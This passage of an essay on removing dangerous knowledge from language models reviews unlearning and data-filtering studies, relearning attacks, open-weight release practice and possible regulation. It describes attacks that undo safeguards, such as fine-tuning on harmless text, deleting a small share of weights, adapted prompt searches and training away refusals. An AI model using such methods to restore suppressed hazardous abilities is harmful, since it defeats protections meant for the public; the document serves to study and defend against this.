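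Łucki and colleagues also found prompts that worked against RMU. RMU's designers had tried an automated search for strings of characters that would do this, but it failed. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to how RMU works and found text that, when placed before a question, raised the model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%. They used the model's weights to guide the search, which ordinary users of a closed model could not do.

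### Why knowledge returns

One explanation is that unlearning adds a kind of switch that suppresses a whole subject. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, call it an inhibitor. If a single inhibitor covers many facts, retraining on a few of them turns it off for all. This would explain why Deeb and Roger recovered facts they had not retrained the model on. It also fits a result from Łucki and colleagues, who restored much of the RMU model's knowledge by deleting 0.9% of its weights.

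Another explanation is that the unlearned model stays too close to the original. The distance between two sets of weights w and v is

√((w₁ − v₁)² + (w₂ − v₂)² + …).

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. They used unlearning methods to remove the effect of some unusual pictures of aeroplanes, and accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%. Further training on only the other pictures brought it back to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never been trained on the removed pictures stayed at 50% after the same further training, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept some trace of them. Relearning was harder after methods that moved the weights further from the original.

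The direction of a change may matter as well as its size. A model's activations vary a lot along some directions, called dominant components, and only slightly along others, called minor components. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) derives how many training steps it takes to reverse a change along one component. The number grows in proportion to

1/σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that component. Reversing a change along a component with a hundredth of the variance would therefore take about a hundred times as many steps. If unlearning leaves the minor components almost untouched, an attacker can reverse it quickly. The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions, so real models may not follow it exactly.

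Researchers disagree about which harmless text works best for relearning. Hu and colleagues found that related text restored more knowledge than unrelated text. They suggest that facts which often appear together stay linked, so restoring one helps restore the other. In one test, they trained a model on lists of names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then used unlearning to remove them. Retraining on text that ended at "Anthony" restored the pair every time if the pair had appeared seven times in each list, but never if it had appeared once.

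Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that sentence structure matters more than topic in bringing back removed knowledge. They made a model forget the full names of invented authors. Training it on questions with the same wording about different authors restored the names much more effectively than training it on other questions about the same authors, which often did little.

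They also re-examined a benchmark that had favoured the topic explanation and found that the more closely related texts had received more training steps. When they gave every text the same number of steps, most of the difference disappeared. On the benchmark's Harry Potter test, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. Their comparison is fairer, but wording may matter most in tests like TOFU, where many questions follow the same pattern.

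These explanations are compatible, because a small change to the weights could create a single inhibitor, and sentences with the right structure could be especially good at turning it off.

### Making unlearning last

Yoon and colleagues' remedy is to paraphrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the model does not link forgetting to one kind of sentence. This reduced relearning and did less harm to the model's other abilities.

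Qian and colleagues try to create several inhibitors instead of one. In layered unlearning, the developer divides the forget set into parts, such as A, B and C. The developer first trains the model to forget A while retaining B and C, then to forget A and B while retaining C, and finally to forget all three. Retraining on B should then turn off the later inhibitors but leave the one that covers only A in place.

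This worked in only one direction. In a simple classification task with two parts, A and B, retraining on B raised accuracy on A to 30%, compared with 93% after ordinary unlearning. But retraining on A still raised accuracy on B to 96%. Layered RMU showed a similar one-way barrier in Zephyr-7B. The barrier was weaker against retraining on ordinary text than on multiple-choice questions, so an attacker with suitable text could get around much of it.

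Sharpness-aware training tries to make forgetting survive small changes to the weights. Instead of minimising the unlearning error L only at the current weights w, it minimises the worst error nearby:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε),

where ε is a change to the weights and ρ limits its size. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that NPO leaves a model at a "sharp" minimum, where a slight change is enough to undo the forgetting. It reports that adding sharpness-aware training made NPO about as robust as a much more expensive method called TAR.

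*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested image classifiers and found that the benefit was mostly modest. After light retraining on the forgotten pictures, accuracy on them rose by 8.6 percentage points with one ordinary method and by 8.5 points with its sharpness-aware version. The largest improvement was for a different method, where the sharpness-aware version reduced the rise from 13.1 points to 8.3.

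During training, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the weights the attack started from so that it achieves less. This can prepare a model for attacks like the simulated ones, but a real attacker can choose another kind. Deeb and Roger point out that TAR's designers found it vulnerable to fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing less fluent. In Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, TAR was no more resistant than the unlearning method it builds on.

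A claim that a defence resists relearning is only as reliable as the attacks its designers tried. *BLADE* (2026), for example, tested its method with reworded questions in five runs, but tested relearning in only one run, on a limited scale. Deeb and Roger tried many training settings against RepNoise, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, and eventually reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model.

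### Knowledge the model never learned

Data filtering has produced the most durable results, because a model has no hidden copy of something it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 filtering study described earlier, O'Brien and colleagues attacked their 6.9-billion-parameter models by fine-tuning them on papers related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, the longest attack in the study. That was more than ten times what models protected after training could withstand. Earlier methods had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

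Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia text did not improve their performance on the dangerous questions either. By contrast, circuit breaking, which impairs the processing of dangerous text, quickly stopped working. This matters for honest users too, because a company that adapts a model to its own documents could accidentally remove a safeguard like circuit breaking.

The attack was still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, and used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. These results show that the filtered models resist an attacker with a small budget, but they don't show what would happen if someone spent a hundred times as much.

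Filtered models can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, although adding circuit breaking helps prevent this. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied a passage containing the answer, none of the defences worked, even in combination.

### How much retraining counts as resistance?

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent. They removed medical documents from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous ones. Throughout pre-training, they also took occasional gradient ascent steps on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at medicine. Gradient ascent tends to ruin a model when used after training, but here the model could recover its other abilities as training continued.

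They then counted how many tokens of medical research text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows the results for models with about one billion parameters.

| Protection | Tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 1× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 150,000 | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 230,000 | 2.2× |
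| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2,090,000 | 20× |

Suppression's advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. RMU's stayed between 1.3 and 1.5 times at every size. But two million tokens is only about 1.6 million words, or 0.01% of the largest model's pre-training data.

In this test, document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 305 million. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. A model may quickly learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers, and so predict them well, before it can answer hard questions about them. The models and subjects also differed, and Glarou and Jaggi chose the fastest training settings for attacking each model. A statement that a model "withstands 300 million tokens" therefore means little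 without a description of the test and the attack.

None of these language-model experiments used a model with more than about eight billion parameters, and the models in the 2026 studies were no larger than those in the earlier ones. Xiaomi's open model from September 2026 has a trillion parameters. Filtering may work better in larger models, since *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that removing viral proteins from the training data generally affected larger models more. However, a more capable model may be better at inferring missing facts from its remaining knowledge.

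### Closed models

For a closed model that customers cannot fine-tune, unlearning can add a useful layer of protection. Users cannot cancel patterns in the activations, delete weights or run the retraining attacks, so they must rely on prompts. Prompts can recover the removed knowledge, but the company also has filters and account bans. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety, even if it remains in the weights. The company still has to test the exact version it serves, especially if it compresses the model to save money.

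Fine-tuning services weaken this protection. Hu and colleagues point out that a customer could carry out their attack through one without holding the weights. A company that screens customers' training data for dangerous material might find nothing wrong, because the text that restores the knowledge can be harmless. It would be safer to test each fine-tuned model for the removed knowledge before the customer can use it, and to repeat the unlearning if necessary.

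Filtering suits closed models well because the company can decide who gets access to the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model consult a database of sensitive research only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory could then get detailed help from the same model that the public uses.

### Models with public weights

Current evidence does not support relying on unlearning once a model's weights are public. Training on ten harmless examples undid most of RMU's effect, and ordinary compression can undo other methods without any training. Even someone who only types questions into a model could download a version that somebody else has retrained.

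Filtering supports the more limited claim that restoring the missing knowledge takes more data, computing power and effort. That could hinder a novice who does not know which papers to collect. Filtering offers much less protection against someone who can find the papers and give them to the model, although O'Brien and colleagues note that such a person could also read them without a model's help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to tampering and ways of testing it as unsolved problems.

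Attackers can also keep trying new methods on a published model for as long as copies exist. Łucki and colleagues published their adapted prompt search about six months after RMU appeared, and anyone who had downloaded an RMU model could run the search on their copy.

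## Could a government require dangerous knowledge to be removed?

None of the AI laws described so far requires a developer to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A government that wanted such a rule would probably start with open-weight models, because nobody can recall their weights or control who uses them. It could let a developer publish the weights only after showing that the model lacks certain abilities. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so the law would have to define how difficult they must be to undo.

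### What open-weight developers do now

The best-documented case is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the model's training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The cut had little measurable effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cut, after the researchers had trained both to stop refusing.

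The researchers then attacked gpt-oss the way a skilled group with at least $1 million worth of computing power could. They trained away almost all of its refusals without harming its other abilities. They also trained it on hacking challenges and on biology tasks in which it could use a web browser. The resulting model was still weaker overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both subjects. On external biology tests, it scored about three to five points above an open model from DeepSeek.

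OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that, in deciding whether to release the model, OpenAI considered whether an attacker could fine-tune it to reach the High threshold and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both. It therefore justified the release on the grounds that the model was too weak to add much danger, not that dangerous knowledge had been removed. This argument becomes harder to make as models improve.

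The leading Chinese open models are already more capable. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models tested, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

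In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. The two institutes published these results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

Few developers report much about removal. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, in some cases in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone deliberately tampers with the model. The other developers may have done more than they reported.

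At least one other company has since reported such a test. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the American company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a fine-tuning study and tests by four outside organisations on Inkling, the company's open-weight model. The company is interested in reducing dangerous abilities through data filtering or later training, but calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution".

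The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists filtering training data as an example of a safety measure but does not require it. Signatories choose measures that suit the risk and how they release the model. Those measures must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, so refusal training alone would be a weak safeguard for a dangerous open-weight model.

Some developers already use data filtering to justify open release, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute tested filtering on models of proteins and found that it worked selectively but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A removal rule would make developers prove that such a justification holds before they release their models.

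### Three ways to write the rule

A government could regulate the training data, the model's abilities, or the difference between a new model and those already available.

| Type of rule | What the developer has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training data did not include certain material | The model may have the ability anyway |
| Ability | The model does badly on a test, even after an attack | The tester may miss the best attack |
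| Comparison | The model adds little to what existing open models can do | Small additions build up |

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that rules on training data might not work, since a developer could remove a lot of biology data without making the model noticeably worse at biology. Compliance is also hard to check. Cryptographic methods could one day let a developer prove what it left out without revealing the rest of its data, but they currently need far too much computing power for large models.

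Rules that compare a new model with existing open models are easier to meet, but they become looser with every release. If each new model may score up to four points above the best existing open model, ten releases could raise the best score by 40 points without anyone breaking the rule. Thinking Machines Lab also says matching existing models is not a sufficient reason to release a model.

An ability rule is closest to what the government cares about. It could require that

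S(a) ≤ τ for every attack a that costs no more than B,

where S(a) is the model's score on a test of dangerous ability after the attack, τ is the highest score allowed, and B is the attacker's budget. A tester can try only some of the possible attacks, so a pass means that nobody has found a successful one within the budget.

### Choosing the knowledge and the test

Lawmakers would first have to decide which knowledge is too dangerous to publish. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) accept that some of it is easy to identify, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But a person can work out the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and removing all high-school chemistry would be absurd.

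A short list would spare more useful science, but it might not work. Studies collected in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggest that filtering lasts longer when it covers a whole scientific field than when it covers a niche topic. The law could name an ability instead of listing documents, such as giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat, but scientists would then have to turn that phrase into a test.

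The test questions need to stay private, because a developer could train a model to fail them just as easily as Wallace and colleagues used the public WMDP questions as training material for their simulated attack. The tester should also let the model search the web and read documents, because real users will do the same.

### How much retraining must the model withstand?

The budget B should be stated in money, because counts of training steps can make an attack sound harder than it is. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps, but that attack would have cost only about $140. OpenAI imagined an attacker who could spend at least 7,000 times as much. No experiment described so far shows that removal can survive an attack on that scale.

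The budget also has to allow for falling costs, since the weights will stay available for years. If the cost of an attack halves every eight months, as the cost of training has, an attack that costs $1 million on release day will cost $125,000 two years later.

B should be set at what the richest person or group likely to publish a retrained copy could spend, rather than at what a typical criminal could afford. Once one person has paid for the retraining and published the result, everyone else can download it for free. People have already shared thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards trained away. A government could also make it illegal to publish a model after restoring the forbidden knowledge, which would at least give hosting sites a reason to delete such models.

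### Who should run the test, and who should see the list?

Developers should not be the only ones to test their own models. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands of fine-tuning examples, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found that even the best defences last only several hundred training steps when outside teams attack them. A developer who wants to release a model also has little reason to look for an attack that would prevent the release.

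Outside testers need versions of the model that the public will not get. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, describes testing a closed model this way in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received several versions, including one with no biological safeguards. It found that an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. The work took 18 days from first access to final report.

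OpenAI could have corrected that problem after release, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, so testing would have to finish before publication. It would also have to use the exact file the developer intends to publish. The regulator could record a hash of that file to check that nobody changes it afterwards.

Attackers could use a detailed public list of forbidden material to learn what to look for. If the list were entirely secret, developers would not know how to comply, and scientists could not object that it covered harmless research. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the broad subjects, the attacker's budget and the pass mark, and show the questions only to approved laboratories. CAISI already keeps its biology questions private.

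A government can easily be too secretive about its tests. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, reports that in 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but did not publish it. A university that wanted to release a model could not prepare for a test based on an unpublished framework.

### Can a model be useful without the dangerous knowledge?

Much dangerous knowledge is also useful, and whether an answer is dangerous can depend on who is asking. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs a single reaction explained. The explanation might be harmless by itself, and a chemistry student might ask for it too. No removal method can take into account what else the user knows.

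A removal rule could still be worthwhile if it made attacks harder for novices, who are most likely to need a model's help. It would do the least damage to useful science if it covered only the few subjects with the worst possible consequences. But it would still hurt some legitimate researchers, especially those who rely on open models because they can't afford or get access to a closed one.

A capable model may also work out what its developer removed. Suppose facts A and B together imply C. To stop the model from inferring C, the developer has to remove A or B as well, or make the model worse at reasoning. This objection becomes stronger as models get better at reasoning.

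It is weaker for practical skills, which are harder to deduce than facts. After its extra training, gpt-oss did well on written biology questions but still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. The model dates from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A model can also look things up. Human experts search more effectively than beginners, so a model that knows little about virology might be bad at finding and using the right papers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports no direct test of this in large models. A government should want such a test before it passes a law, because the rule would achieve little if a filtered model with web access helped a novice nearly as much as an unfiltered one.

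### Hacking skill and coding skill

Removal is much less promising for cybersecurity, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. For example, companies pay security testers to build working attacks on their own software. A model trained without hacking guides could also still reason about code. GLM-5.2's behaviour is consistent with this, since it refused requests that sounded malicious but carried out technical tasks that did not.

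A government could use staged release for cyber abilities instead. The developer would first offer the model through a monitored service and give defenders early access, then publish the weights once defenders have had time to fix the flaws the model finds. Thinking Machines Lab proposes stages like these. Staged release suits software better than biology because a company can send out a security update within days, while a new vaccine takes much longer.

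### What if rivals publish unfiltered models?

An attacker can choose the most helpful model available, so filtering most models achieves little if an equally capable one remains unfiltered. A US rule that applied only to American developers would not have covered GLM-5.2.

Governments have some influence over foreign models, but little once the weights are public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. A removal rule could similarly apply to cloud companies, hosting sites and businesses that build products on a model. This would reduce ordinary use of unfiltered models, but a determined person could still find a copy.

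In the summer of 2026 the White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the White House had not imposed a general ban and was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases.

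China might eventually want a similar rule. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, but also for security and control. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not decided how to balance these goals. An agreement limited to the most dangerous biology would be a relatively small burden on both countries' developers, since O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss outside biology from filtering it out.

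Even a partial rule could be useful if it delayed the spread of a dangerous ability. If the best unfiltered model were six months behind the best filtered one, governments would have up to six months to prepare. But when the leading open model is unfiltered, as could have happened with GLM-5.2, a rule that doesn't cover it causes no delay.

### Keeping the knowledge and restricting access

Anthropic leaves dangerous knowledge in its strongest public model and restricts who can use that knowledge. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

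Safeguards have advantages over removing the knowledge from the model. An approved vaccine laboratory can use the model's full abilities, and Anthropic can adjust the safeguards at any time without retraining the model. But the safeguards have to withstand every user who tries to get past them, and Anthropic has to identify its customers correctly. Unauthorised users had already gained access to an earlier Mythos model in April.

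Restricted access also depends on weight security. A thief who stole the weights would get all of Mythos's knowledge, whichever product the stolen copy came from. Assessors have placed Anthropic's security at or below SL3. If the public product used a filtered model instead, a thief who stole a copy of that model would gain less. The company could then keep the complete model on a few heavily guarded servers for approved users. It would have to pay for a second model, though methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a removable part might reduce that cost.

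A law could let developers publish the weights of models that passed the removal test and offer those that failed only as a service, with identity checks and monitoring. Such a law would not depend on unlearning improving, but it would keep the most capable models closed until a removal method could pass the test. Its supporters would have to accept the resulting concentration of power.

### Erasure rights and orders to delete models

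Privacy law has dealt with a similar problem for longer. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, with some exceptions. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often assume this right covers models trained on the data, but that lawyers still dispute this.

Machine unlearning can mean *removal*, which takes away the influence of particular training data, or *suppression*, which stops certain information from appearing in a model's answers. Retraining from scratch without that data achieves removal. Most unlearning methods for language models achieve only suppression, so they would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly required removal.

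Removing data from a model does not guarantee that the model won't reveal the same information. A model that was never trained on a person's medical records might still infer their illness from details in the prompt and from patterns in data about similar people. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the law. If the problem was that the company used the data without consent, retraining the model without that data could be enough. If the person wants the information to stay private, the company may also need to filter the model's answers.

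Courts have sometimes accepted suppressing information instead of deleting it. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Google had to hide certain links from search results on its European sites, but not worldwide. Google did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data.

US regulators have also ordered companies to delete entire models, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021, for example, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. A company facing such an order would much prefer to unlearn the disputed data. But unlearning might let it keep most of the benefit of the data, and the regulator would find it hard to check that the data's influence had gone.

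Deadlines create another difficulty, because California gives companies 45 days to respond to a deletion request, or 90 with an extension, while pre-training a large model can take months. The company also has to find the data. If someone asks it to remove their photographs, it has to decide whether that includes family pictures and crowd scenes with them in the background.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that judges and regulators define what counts as reasonable effort for each purpose instead of expecting perfect results. That could work for many privacy requests, where a company can filter out a remaining trace when someone reports it. Reasonable effort is a poor standard for publishing a model with dangerous biological knowledge, because the developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.
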